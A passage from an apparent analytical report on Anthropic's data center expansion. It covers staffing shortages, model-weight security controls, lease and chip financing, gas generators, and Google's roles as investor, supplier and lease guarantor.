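But these sums leave out the rent on the unused building and the sales the chips would have supported. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished between capacity Anthropic has under contract and capacity that is powered and online. The analyst saw late sites as a threat to Anthropic's growth and profit margins.

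A manager who can bring a gigawatt online one week earlier saves the company about $130 million, at $19 million a day. Hundreds of people affect the date, so it is hard to prove that one manager made the difference. Still, the potential saving helps explain why Anthropic wants people who have already delivered sites of this size.

### What experience adds

Some of this experience is recorded in reference designs, which are standard plans that a company reuses from site to site. Engineers with a good reference design do not have to lay out every pipe and cable again, and suppliers can keep making the same parts. The employer owns the plans, but an engineer who helped write them can still remember why the team rejected the alternatives, and can write a new set faster than someone without that knowledge.

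Supplier relations are partly personal. An experienced buyer knows which factories deliver on time and whom to call when one does not. But a manager who leaves Google cannot take along its equipment orders or its place in line for transformers. Anthropic has to place its own orders or rely on developers that have already ordered equipment.

Experienced staff also know how these buildings fail, which is hard to learn from drawings. If the pumps stop in a liquid-cooled hall, the chips can overheat within seconds or minutes, sooner than in an air-cooled hall, so the pumps need backup power that takes over almost at once. Dirt or corrosion can block the narrow channels in the cooling plates on the chips, and a leak can ruin the servers below it. Operators have to keep the liquid clean, remove trapped air and know which valve to close first.

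The electrical load is also unusual. Thousands of chips that train one model may start and stop calculating together, so the site's power draw can jump or fall quickly. Generators and backup batteries designed for steadier loads may handle this badly. Donnellan and colleagues warned that GPUs bring electrical volatility and that cooling failures may become more complex as racks get denser.

Google announced its first liquid-cooled TPUs in 2018, so its staff have had years to learn these lessons. It has also used fiber optic cables to link data centers in Ohio, and others across Nebraska and Iowa, so they can work as one. Vaughan described this as a way to pool scarce power from several places. Much of this knowledge should be useful at Anthropic, which also runs TPUs. Less of it will carry over to sites with Nvidia or Amazon chips, where the racks and cooling connections differ.

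Anthropic seems to be looking for this kind of knowledge. It wants its senior capacity delivery managers to be able to work "without a playbook" and with few tools, and it expects them to write standard procedures for later projects. A new manager at a company that has built data centers for 20 years would find many of those procedures already in place.

### Protecting the model weights

Data center staff also have to protect the data on the machines, the most valuable of which is a model's weights, the numerical values that result from its training. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it and without the developer's safeguards against misuse.

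Anthropic tightened its protection of weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The standard involves more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and the access expires automatically. Another limits how fast data can leave the secure systems. Because the weights are very large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

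A limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building, though. Anthropic's report on the standard listed physical attacks among six routes to the weights, but its examples were office break-ins and the coercion of employees. Most of the physical measures it named were also for offices, such as monitoring and rules for guests. The company required partners that host its models to have equivalent controls. Its examples of these mostly concerned accounts, software and access records, and none mentioned fences or guards.

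Anthropic's *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security* describes the company taking on responsibilities that cloud providers handled when they guarded the machines. Anthropic wants its data center security team, which works in Peter Sarossy's field, to give the rest of the company the same assurance about its machines that a hyperscaler would.

Anthropic's *Data Center Physical Security Lead* covers door access, cameras, intrusion alarms and the perimeter. The company also plans security during construction, when hundreds of contractors come and go. Anthropic says in *Lead, Data Center Security Delivery (Construction to Operations)* that several of its campuses are under construction at once.

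Anthropic's *Data Center Security Engineer* describes the team's responsibilities as running "from the physical facility up to the booted node", meaning a server that has started up. Before a server joins the fleet, it has to pass a check, called attestation, that it is running approved low-level software. If it breaks, the system should isolate it from the network, and a technician should be able to reach it only with a valid work order. When staff retire a server, they have to verify that they have handled it properly, so that no sensitive data leaves with it.

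Anthropic says in the same advertisement that many of these rules still depend on people following procedures, and that the new engineer will build systems to enforce them. A job advertisement shows what a company intends to build, so it is weak evidence of how well its sites are protected today.

Anthropic's published ASL-3 commitments are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They do not cover attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic, or by insiders who have access to the systems that process weights. A technician who repairs those systems does not clearly belong to either group of insiders.

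Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, says the company plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models with more dangerous abilities, it recommends that the whole industry move to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, but it does not commit Anthropic to doing so alone.

Anthropic's other plans are goals rather than guarantees. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete most of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, but doubts that it can move its work onto fully isolated networks within the next one or two years. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) also preserves an October 2024 plan, which the company described as non-binding, to search its premises regularly for hidden surveillance devices and intruders.

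### How scarce are these workers?

Industry surveys show a growing shortage of data center staff. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 53 percent of 607 operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46 percent of 650 a year earlier. Donnellan and colleagues judged the increase statistically significant. Twenty-eight percent had lost staff to competitors. The share with trouble keeping staff stayed at 33 percent, so the recent change is more in hiring than in retention.

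Electrical skills have become especially scarce. Of the survey's 572 respondents, 38 percent reported a gap in these skills, up 13 percentage points from 2023. The survey links the demand to the gigawatts of new electrical equipment that companies are building and testing. Adam Johnson, Anthropic's first known recruit from Google's data centers, is an electrical lead.

The shortage already affects schedules. Uptime Institute's separate staffing survey had 864 respondents between July and September 2025. Of the 253 who answered a question about staff shortages at their customers' data centers, most reported some delay or disruption to their own business. Hiring was one of the greatest challenges for 37 percent of 318 respondents, slightly below equipment lead times at 42 percent and lowering costs at 40 percent. Better recruitment would thus remove only one of the obstacles to faster construction.

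These figures cover a much broader group than the people who left Google. Junior operations staff had the highest turnover in the 2025 survey, and in 2026 they tied with electrical staff for the largest skills gap. The respondents included banks, governments and telecommunications companies, whose data centers may be far smaller than a gigawatt campus. Neither survey includes a separate figure for managers who can lead the building of such a campus.

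Uptime Institute's *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis* (2025) compared enterprises, which run data centers for their own use, with colocation companies, which rent out space in theirs. Enterprises were more than five times as likely to report losing someone who had worked there for over ten years. The comparison includes only 120 enterprise and 82 colocation respondents. Rose Weinschenk, who wrote the paper, thought that competitors may have hired some of these veterans but that many were probably retiring.

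Few operators run equipment as dense as an AI data center's, which may be the best evidence that experience with these sites is scarce. Only about one in seven of the 676 respondents to the 2026 question on rack density had any rack above 50 kilowatts. A Vera Rubin site would have thousands of racks, each drawing several times that much.

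## Why does Anthropic now need its own data center staff?

Since late 2025, Anthropic has been leasing data centers that other companies have not finished building, and contracting separately for the chips and electricity for them. Anthropic now has to do much of the work its cloud providers used to do to make sure the buildings, chips and electricity are ready on time and work together.

### From one plan to a dozen sites

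In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centers with Fluidstack, a British company that develops and operates them. The first sites, in Texas and New York, would open during 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first large building program Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through a cloud company.

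At the usual estimates of $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, $50 billion would pay for about one gigawatt, chips included. By February 2026, Anthropic's managers were discussing 10 GW, but the plan had not gone beyond discussions. In April, the company advertised for people to negotiate leases in London and Sydney. By June, it had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases in the United States, totaling over 1 GW, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Preliminary Leases for Over 1GW of U.S. Data Center Capacity*.

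A preliminary agreement sets out the main terms, but either side can usually still withdraw. One example is Monarch, a West Virginia campus that the London company Nscale is developing. Microsoft signed a letter of intent in March but withdrew in the summer, and Anthropic took the first of the three planned buildings, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*.

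Several of Anthropic's binding leases came in the second half of the year. In July it leased a campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin mining company, for $19 billion over 20 years, according to *Anthropic потратит $19 млрд на аренду у TeraWulf ЦОД Jusitified Data* (2026) on the Russian technology site ServerNews. The campus will supply up to 401 MW to computers, and its first phase should open in the second half of 2027. In August Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner, agreed to lease Anthropic 191 MW for 20 years, according to ServerNews' *GIC и Macquarie основали Theseus Infrastructure для обслуживания нужд Anthropic* (2026).

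Anthropic's partnership with Macquarie and GIC, also announced in August, covers a planned series of buildings. According to Macquarie (2026), the two investors will provide most of the equity for each project through a new company, Theseus Infrastructure. The partners will look for sites together, starting in the United States. Anthropic gains a landlord with money ready for several projects, but it needs staff who can judge the sites.

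The lease with EverWind in Nova Scotia followed in October. EverWind plans to put more than C$10 billion into the campus and its wind farms, according to CNA.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has kept renting computing capacity. At Monarch, Nscale will install Nvidia's chips and rent them to Anthropic for six years, much as a cloud provider would. The campus is off the public grid and will run on natural gas, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In a similar deal, the cloud company Lambda will supply Nvidia capacity from a site of about 350 MW in Nueces County, Texas, according to *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026). Nvidia holds the lease on that building.

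These projects are at very different stages. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Site or plan | Size | What Anthropic gets | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Anthropic Direct site | — | A dedicated building | Running since 2026 |
| River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW | A dedicated building | Under construction, due in 2027 |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | 401 MW | A dedicated building | Signed, first phase due in late 2027 |
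| Riot Platforms | 191 MW | A dedicated building | Signed |
| Point Tupper, Nova Scotia | — | Data center capacity | Signed |
| Monarch, West Virginia | 460 MW | Rented compute | Signed, due in late 2027 |
| Nueces County, Texas | About 350 MW | Rented compute | Signed, under development |
| Volta Infra, Norway | 133 MW | Rented compute | Signed |
| Theseus Infrastructure | — | Dedicated buildings | Partnership formed, US sites first |
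| Long-term target | At least 10 GW | — | Discussed in February 2026 |

Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on The Information's reporting, put Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. Most of the 2026 capacity must be rented, because Anthropic's first dedicated site opened only that year.

Anthropic may find it harder to get data centers than chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced about $15.2 billion of loans for five Fluidstack data centers, which can supply 1.43 GW to computers. The Kentucky and Riot leases would bring the total to about 2 GW, but Anthropic has agreed to lease TPUs that need about 4.5 GW. Leases that are not yet public probably cover some of the difference. The Financial Times' *Inside the $900bn data centre bet behind Anthropic’s IPO* (2026), as retold in Greek by ot.gr,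 counted about a dozen data centers under construction for Anthropic across North America. Even so, the company seems to need much more finished space within a few years.

### How Anthropic Direct works

Under Anthropic Direct, its program for custom-built data centers, Anthropic commits to the building first and the AI chips, or accelerators, later. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". This order makes sense because chips can improve a great deal during construction.

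Anthropic owns very little of its data center infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, while its signed leases that had not yet started, including chip leases, rose from about $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

Global Data Center Hub wrote that a building leased today could use whichever chips were available when it was finished. That is true only if engineers design the electrical and cooling systems to support different chips, which requires extra equipment and costs more. A tenant therefore has a good reason to employ its own design and electrical leads.

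#### River Bend

At least five companies share the work at River Bend. Hut 8 is developing the building, and Fluidstack leases it for Anthropic's use. A separate investment company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic. Google guarantees the rent, which helped Hut 8 borrow $3.25 billion at 6.2 percent interest.

The site is about two miles from a nuclear power station, and high-voltage lines and four gas pipelines cross the land. Crews began leveling it in February 2026. They built most of the substation and put up the steel frame of the 55,000-square-meter building in four months, according to ot.gr.

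Hut 8 used to build bitcoin mines, and its chief executive, Asher Genoot, said this had taught the company which parts of an ordinary data center were more elaborate than necessary. Some of that experience should be useful. But switching off a data center that serves Claude when power runs short would interrupt service to customers, whereas a bitcoin mine would lose only the income from those hours. Anthropic needs engineers who can tell a harmless simplification from a dangerous one, ideally before construction begins.

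#### The Broadcom leases

The chips are the expensive part, and Anthropic has arranged to pay for many of them over five years. In June 2026 Big Sky, an investment vehicle led by the private equity firm Apollo and backed by Broadcom, agreed to buy about 875,000 TPUs. The chips will need roughly 1 GW of power across four data centers, including River Bend. Anthropic will pay about $7.2 billion a year for them and can buy them for a nominal price at the end. This is close to buying the chips in installments, at about $41,000 each.

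Anthropic then agreed to lease TPUs for another 3.5 GW. Forlini gave the rent as $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. This rent and the $36 billion for the Big Sky chips make up the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases in the prospectus.

The banks and investors that pay for the equipment want protection in case Anthropic stops paying. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and network equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Under Broadcom's guarantee, if Anthropic defaults, the equipment is sold and Broadcom pays the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the amount still owed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune article.

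If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion, the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount ($29 billion). The lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability is about $43 billion, which it would face only if the equipment were almost worthless.

The resale price is a concern. Andrew Giudici of the credit rating agency KBRA noted that TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer customers use them. Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover part of the rent, through convertible notes that Broadcom can turn into Anthropic shares. The interest rate is 9 percent, but it rises to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, which is when it would be most likely to need the loans.

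### What Anthropic hopes to gain

Cost is one reason Anthropic is taking on this work. ot.gr cites a Financial Times estimate that the leased TPUs will cost about $7 billion per gigawatt per year, before interest. The Kentucky lease adds about $2.4 billion per gigawatt per year, and electricity might add another half a billion, for a total of about $10 billion. By comparison, the investment bank Evercore ISI estimated that a gigawatt from SpaceX would cost about $30 billion a year at the price of SpaceX's first deal with Anthropic.

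The comparison with SpaceX makes Anthropic Direct look better than it is. SpaceX could provide capacity almost immediately, which is worth paying for when customers are waiting. A gigawatt of Nvidia GPUs also does a different amount of work from a gigawatt of TPUs, and the $10 billion leaves out interest, repairs and staff. The Monarch contract is a fairer comparison because it is a longer rental. It costs up to $44.6 billion for 460 MW over six years, or about $16 billion per gigawatt per year. Compared with that, Anthropic Direct would save about $6 billion per gigawatt per year, or roughly $1.5 billion a year at a site the size of River Bend, which would still pay for a very large team of engineers.

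Anthropic had good reason to want cheaper capacity by the autumn. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of compute bought at short notice. But The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* noted a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

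Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and about $1.71 in the third quarter by the same calculation. It expects to use even more short-term compute soon. Goldman Sachs, which led the share offering, expects Anthropic to start cutting its SpaceX capacity in the second half of 2027, when more of Anthropic's own sites should be open.

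This also explains why Anthropic keeps pressing its partners to finish early. Vaughan wrote in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that Anthropic had signed $530 billion of data center leasing deals and that every server it switched on sooner might be extremely profitable. A new building can bring in new customers as well as replace expensive rented capacity.

Anthropic's other reason is its dependence on competitors. It warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. They might also learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Anthropic Direct reduces these risks only partly, because many of its buildings will hold chips that Google designed, and Google guarantees the rent on some of them.

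### Paying before the capacity works

A cloud customer usually starts paying when the computers are ready. At Monarch, for instance, Nscale can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will owe some payments before the computers work, and it told investors that this exposes it to timing and liquidity risk.

River Bend's share of the rent on the Big Sky chips would be about $1.8 billion a year. If the building opened three months late but the rent began on schedule, Anthropic would pay about $440 million for chips it could not use. The lease may let Anthropic delay some of these payments. At a cloud data center, the provider would more likely bear the cost of a late opening. Anthropic therefore keeps its savings only if its staff can get sites finished on time.

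The size of the commitments is a bigger worry. In November Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion through 2045. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, about $320 billion of this is for purchases. Leases make up most of the rest. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might spend under deals without a fixed price. Because the commitments are promises to pay, they are a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic already has.

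About $447.5 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have to grow by more than half just to cover these payments.

Most of the growth in these commitments came in 2026, the same year as most of the moves from Google. On December 31, 2025, Anthropic had only about $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and another $50.2 billion in leases that had not begun. Forlini wrote that Anthropic had signed $417 billion of deals on that day, but the date must be a mistake. The company took on several hundred billion dollars of obligations within months, while it was still building the team to manage them.

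Anthropic could not easily back out of its computing commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cited Reuters' finding that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of an earlier $518 billion total or would have to pay for it regardless of use. The chip leases last five years, but some agreements for power and buildings last 20, with rents that rise every year. If demand for Claude fell in the 2030s, Anthropic could return old chips or decline to order new ones, but it would still owe rent on the buildings.

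Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called compute the company's most serious business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*. In a letter to investors, Amodei and the other founders admitted that their future spending on compute might look irresponsibly large at first, and promised to be bold but sensible.

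Anthropic argues that it has more often bought too little compute than too much. It says it has underestimated its needs in the past and has consistently had more demand than it could serve. It usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so if its forecast is too low, it has to buy expensive capacity later, as happened in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* put the payments due in the next 12 months at about $70 billion. Anthropic expected to have $213 billion in cash and investments after its share offering, about three times that amount.

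This is a convincing answer for the next two or three years. Few companies could lose so much revenue and still pay their bills. It is less convincing for the 2030s, because unmet demand in 2026 is weak evidence of what customers will want in 2036. Good infrastructure staff can reduce the risk that data centers will open late, but can do little if there are too few customers to use them.

### The gas generators

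In late September 2026, Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas-fired generators from OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier in San Antonio, for about $3.4 billion, or $2 million per megawatt. An ordinary cloud customer would have no use for these generators, which are made by Caterpillar, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Buys Power For AI Data Centres In $3.4 Billion Deal* repeated the Financial Times' description of the deal as the largest known single purchase of power equipment by an AI lab.

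Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR. Unlike a customer who buys electricity, the owner of a generator needs a site, an operating permit, a gas supply and people to maintain it. The deal included engineering and construction services to install the generators, but none of OnePWR's employees moved to Anthropic, according to CNA. Anthropic therefore has to manage the work with its own staff and contractors. Its November advertisement for a specialist in natural gas supply fits this.

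The generators would be enough for about seven buildings like River Bend, though a site that relies on them entirely would need some spares. Their main advantage is speed, since they can supply power while a data center waits for a grid connection. But Anthropic takes on new risks in return. At some planned sites it will pay whatever the gas costs. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of payments under a power contract for an American company that will provide it with data center space.

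In February 2026 Anthropic also promised local people that it would pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and reduce its power use when demand peaks. It said it would cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its sites, although it was still working out how to apply this to space in existing data centers. Before Anthropic can cover an increase, someone has to estimate what prices would have been without the data center. That estimate is difficult to make, and a utility may dispute it.

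Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's total power use, from the grid and from dedicated plants, could produce 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. The estimate depends on sites opening as planned. Local opposition may prevent some from doing so, and permit delays could set Anthropic back as much as late transformers. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters supported several candidates and measures opposed to new data centers.

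### What would a delivery chief in Europe deliver?

John M. Wilson's territory is Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where Anthropic seems to have only one publicly known signed deal for a site, with Volta Infra in Norway. Anthropic will pay $10 billion over six years for 133 MW of hydroelectric-powered capacity with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Forkast. This capacity is less than 3 percent of the 5 GW Parekh gave for 2026.

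Even this is a rental, so Volta should do most of the work. Wilson's team can check progress, agree on how to test the system and reject capacity that does not work. Fluidstack and Nscale are British companies, but the sites they are preparing for Anthropic are in North America. Theseus will also start in the United States.

Anthropic may expand next in Europe. It advertised a job in London for a lease negotiator to cover the main European data center markets, Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, as well as newer ones in northern and southern Europe, according to The Decoder. Authorities in Amsterdam and Dublin have restricted new data centers in recent years because of strained grids, so a site with available power may be easier to find in the Nordic countries or Spain. OpenAI had paused its projects in Britain and Norway by April 2026, which may leave more power and land for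 Anthropic, or may be a sign that building there is expensive.

Wilson could not simply copy an American data center in Europe. European grids run at 50 hertz instead of the American 60, so transformers and generators ordered for Texas may not suit a site in France. Each country also has its own grid operator, planning rules and contractors. A manager who has built in several countries will already know many of these differences.

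If Anthropic signed a European lease in early 2027 and construction took two years, the building would open in 2029. Until then, Wilson would mostly be choosing sites, hiring people and agreeing on designs. Anthropic has little to deliver in the region yet, so Wilson's appointment is a sign of what it intends to build there. The same is true of Australia, where no signed lease seems to be public.

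### Anthropic's own chips

Anthropic is also preparing to design a chip, which is why it hired Amir Salek in August 2026. Little else about the plan is public. The company has committed to TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs, with some TPU deliveries planned as late as 2031, and none of the large contracts that Tom's Hardware listed is for a chip of Anthropic's own design.

A new AI chip usually takes at least two years to go from design to large-scale production. Anthropic's first chips are therefore unlikely to fill a data center before late 2028, and a first attempt could easily take longer. If the chips work, they could lower costs and make the company less dependent on Google and Broadcom, but Anthropic could also be left renting TPUs it no longer prefers.

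The data center team will have to prepare for these chips before anyone knows exactly what the chips will need. A 20-year building lease will outlast several generations of hardware, some of which may be Anthropic's own. Installing spare power and cooling now could avoid an expensive reconstruction later, but the spare equipment will bring in no revenue if the chips never arrive.

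## Why does Google finance a company that hires its staff?

Google finances Anthropic because it profits from Anthropic's growth in several ways. It is Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and guarantor as well as its rival. Google made most of these commitments while its infrastructure staff were leaving for Anthropic, so the departures evidently did not deter it.

### Shareholder, supplier and rival

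By early 2025 Google had invested more than $3 billion in Anthropic and owned 14 percent of it. Google could own at most 15 percent and had no voting rights, board seats or board observers, according to court documents described in Data Center Dynamics' *Google owns 14 percent of generative AI business Anthropic*.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Alphabet planned to invest much more, up to $40 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. Google agreed to put in $10 billion of this that month, and a separate provision in the plan covers up to $20 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Alphabet could swap up to half of that provision for shares at the public offering price, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

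Google has owned 13.7 percent of Anthropic since the offering. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of that stake by about $1.8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The stake was therefore worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price of $83 and $175 billion at the first day's close of $97.17, based on prices in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

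According to thezvi, Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic become ordinary voting shares when Google sells them, so Google can take its profit but cannot use the stake to direct Anthropic.

Much of that profit exists only on paper. Alphabet recorded $77.4 billion of gains on its private investments in the second quarter of 2026, mostly from its Anthropic stake, but only about $3 billion in the third, according to El Espectador's *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*. In the second quarter Alphabet also spent more cash than its business brought in, for the first time since it went public. Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print* put the shortfall at $5.86 billion. Google can use Anthropic's higher value to pay for its own data centers only if it sells its Anthropic shares or borrows against them.

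Google earns cash by supplying Anthropic with computing power. In October 2025, the two companies made a deal for up to one million TPUs in Google's cloud. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for about 3.5 GW of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, an average of nearly $16 billion a year, according to the first public version of its prospectus. The minimum in the confidential draft was $111.1 billion. Anthropic can leave only if Google fails to fix a serious breach of the contract, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also expects to pay Google and other TPU providers another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that they will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

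These are large sums even for Google. Its cloud business had $560.8 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill at the end of September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum is equivalent to about a fifth of that.

Google also earns a fee when its cloud customers buy Claude. In 2025, Amazon and Google together handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales and kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (Business Standard, 2026). In the first half of 2026, Amazon, Google and Microsoft handled 48 percent of sales, or about $7.8 billion. At the 2025 rate, their fees would have totaled about $1.3 billion.

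This income offsets some of what Google loses when customers choose Claude over Gemini. The Gemini app has about a billion users, and Google wants businesses to pay for Gemini too. But if a business buys Claude through Google Cloud instead, Google still collects a fee, and perhaps rent on the chips that run it. Google loses most when the business buys Claude from Amazon and Anthropic runs it on Amazon's chips.

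### How a lease guarantee works

Google's fourth role is guarantor. TeraWulf's campus for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, shows how a lease guarantee, also called a backstop, works.

The campus is on the site of an aluminum smelter that reportedly drew about 480 MW around the clock, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. The smelter's power lines are still there, which spares TeraWulf years of waiting for a grid connection. About 401 MW of the 480 MW will reach the computers, and most of the rest will go to cooling and electrical losses.

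Anthropic's $19 billion lease averages $950 million a year over 20 years, but TeraWulf has to build the campus before it can collect that rent. TeraWulf had $34 million of revenue in its latest quarter and expected to spend $3 billion to $4 billion on the project, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It therefore has to borrow against rent that Anthropic does not yet owe.

Lenders then want to know whether Anthropic will still be paying in the 2040s, and they charge a higher interest rate because they are unsure. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below the investment-grade rating that many cautious investors require.

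On November 4, 2026, TeraWulf announced that Google had agreed to support the financing. S&P Global Ratings rates Alphabet's debt AA+, one notch below its top rating, and Moody's rates it Aa2, two notches below. Lenders can now rely on Alphabet's credit if Anthropic's fails.

Reports differ on what Google promised. ServerNews described a promise to repay the debt if TeraWulf does not. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, described a guarantee of Anthropic's rent. Google's earlier guarantees work the same way. TeraWulf has not published the amount.

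A rent guarantee costs Google nothing as long as Anthropic pays its rent. If a tenant defaults, Google has to cover the lease payments and, in some deals, the electricity bill. In return, it can use the halls itself or sublet them. Under some conditions, it can instead end the guarantee with a single payment. Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*, took these terms from Alphabet's quarterly report, which describes all its guarantees together without naming the tenants.

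Google's guarantee in Kentucky lasts only until Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating, according to Faisal. Anthropic is one notch short of that rating, so the guarantee could end long before the lease does.

TeraWulf was looking for $3.5 billion of debt in July, so each percentage point off the interest rate would save $35 million a year. By December 4 the planned bond sale had grown to about $5 billion, and each point would save $50 million a year.

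The number of points is harder to estimate. Hut 8 borrowed at 6.2 percent for River Bend, which Google also guarantees, while Anthropic's junior debt has traded at around 8.5 percent. A gap of 2.3 points on $5 billion would be $115 million a year, or about 12 percent of the average rent. This estimate is rough, because lenders to River Bend have a claim on a building and holders of junior debt are among the last to be paid.

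Even with Google's support, TeraWulf is selling high-yield bonds (The News International, *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale*, 2026), which are rated below investment grade. The likely reason is construction risk. At Google's earlier sites, the guarantee takes effect only once the data center is running and the tenant's lease has started, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic*. If the Kentucky agreement is similar, bondholders still carry the risk that the buildings open late or never. TeraWulf's main contractor, Fluor, is due to finish them in stages between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028.

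#### The other guaranteed sites

By June 2026 Google had guaranteed leases at five other sites that Anthropic will use: River Bend; TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus near Buffalo, New York; two sites in Texas, at Abernathy and near Colorado City; and one in Sullivan County, Indiana. Fluidstack is the tenant at all five, and Anthropic uses the space through its agreement with Fluidstack. In Kentucky, Anthropic itself is the tenant. Its executives had discussed a Google guarantee for the company's own leases by June, five months before TeraWulf announced one.

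The guarantees do not always cover the whole lease. Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at Lake Mariner, where the leases were worth about $6.7 billion over their first ten years, according to Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025). It backed $1.3 billion of a $9.5 billion commitment at Abernathy, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*.

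Google also received warrants for about 14 percent of the developer TeraWulf in return for the Lake Mariner guarantee, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. Warrants are rights to buy shares at a set price. Barchart's *Google Piles On Off-Balance-Sheet Risk to Fuel Its AI Chip Push* reports that Google has similar rights to 5.4 percent of Cipher Digital, the developer building the site near Colorado City.

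Alphabet's signed lease guarantees grew from $6.5 billion in September 2025 to $48 billion a year later. It had promised another $27.7 billion, including $10 billion for Crux AI, its joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Guarantees for partners' power equipment added $16.2 billion, and a possible duty to buy back TPU systems from customers added $6.6 billion, for a total of $98.5 billion. Not all of this concerns Anthropic, and the total excludes the Kentucky agreement, which came later.

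### What Google gains and what it could lose

Google accepts these risks to sell chips. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs in competition with Nvidia's GPUs. Google calculated internally that TPU revenue would far exceed the cost of guaranteeing the buildings that hold the chips, according to *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单* (张), which cites The Information.

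Google's rivals and partners also support their customers financially. Nvidia supports financing for some of its large buyers, and Broadcom guarantees many of Anthropic's chip leases. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, according to UA.News.

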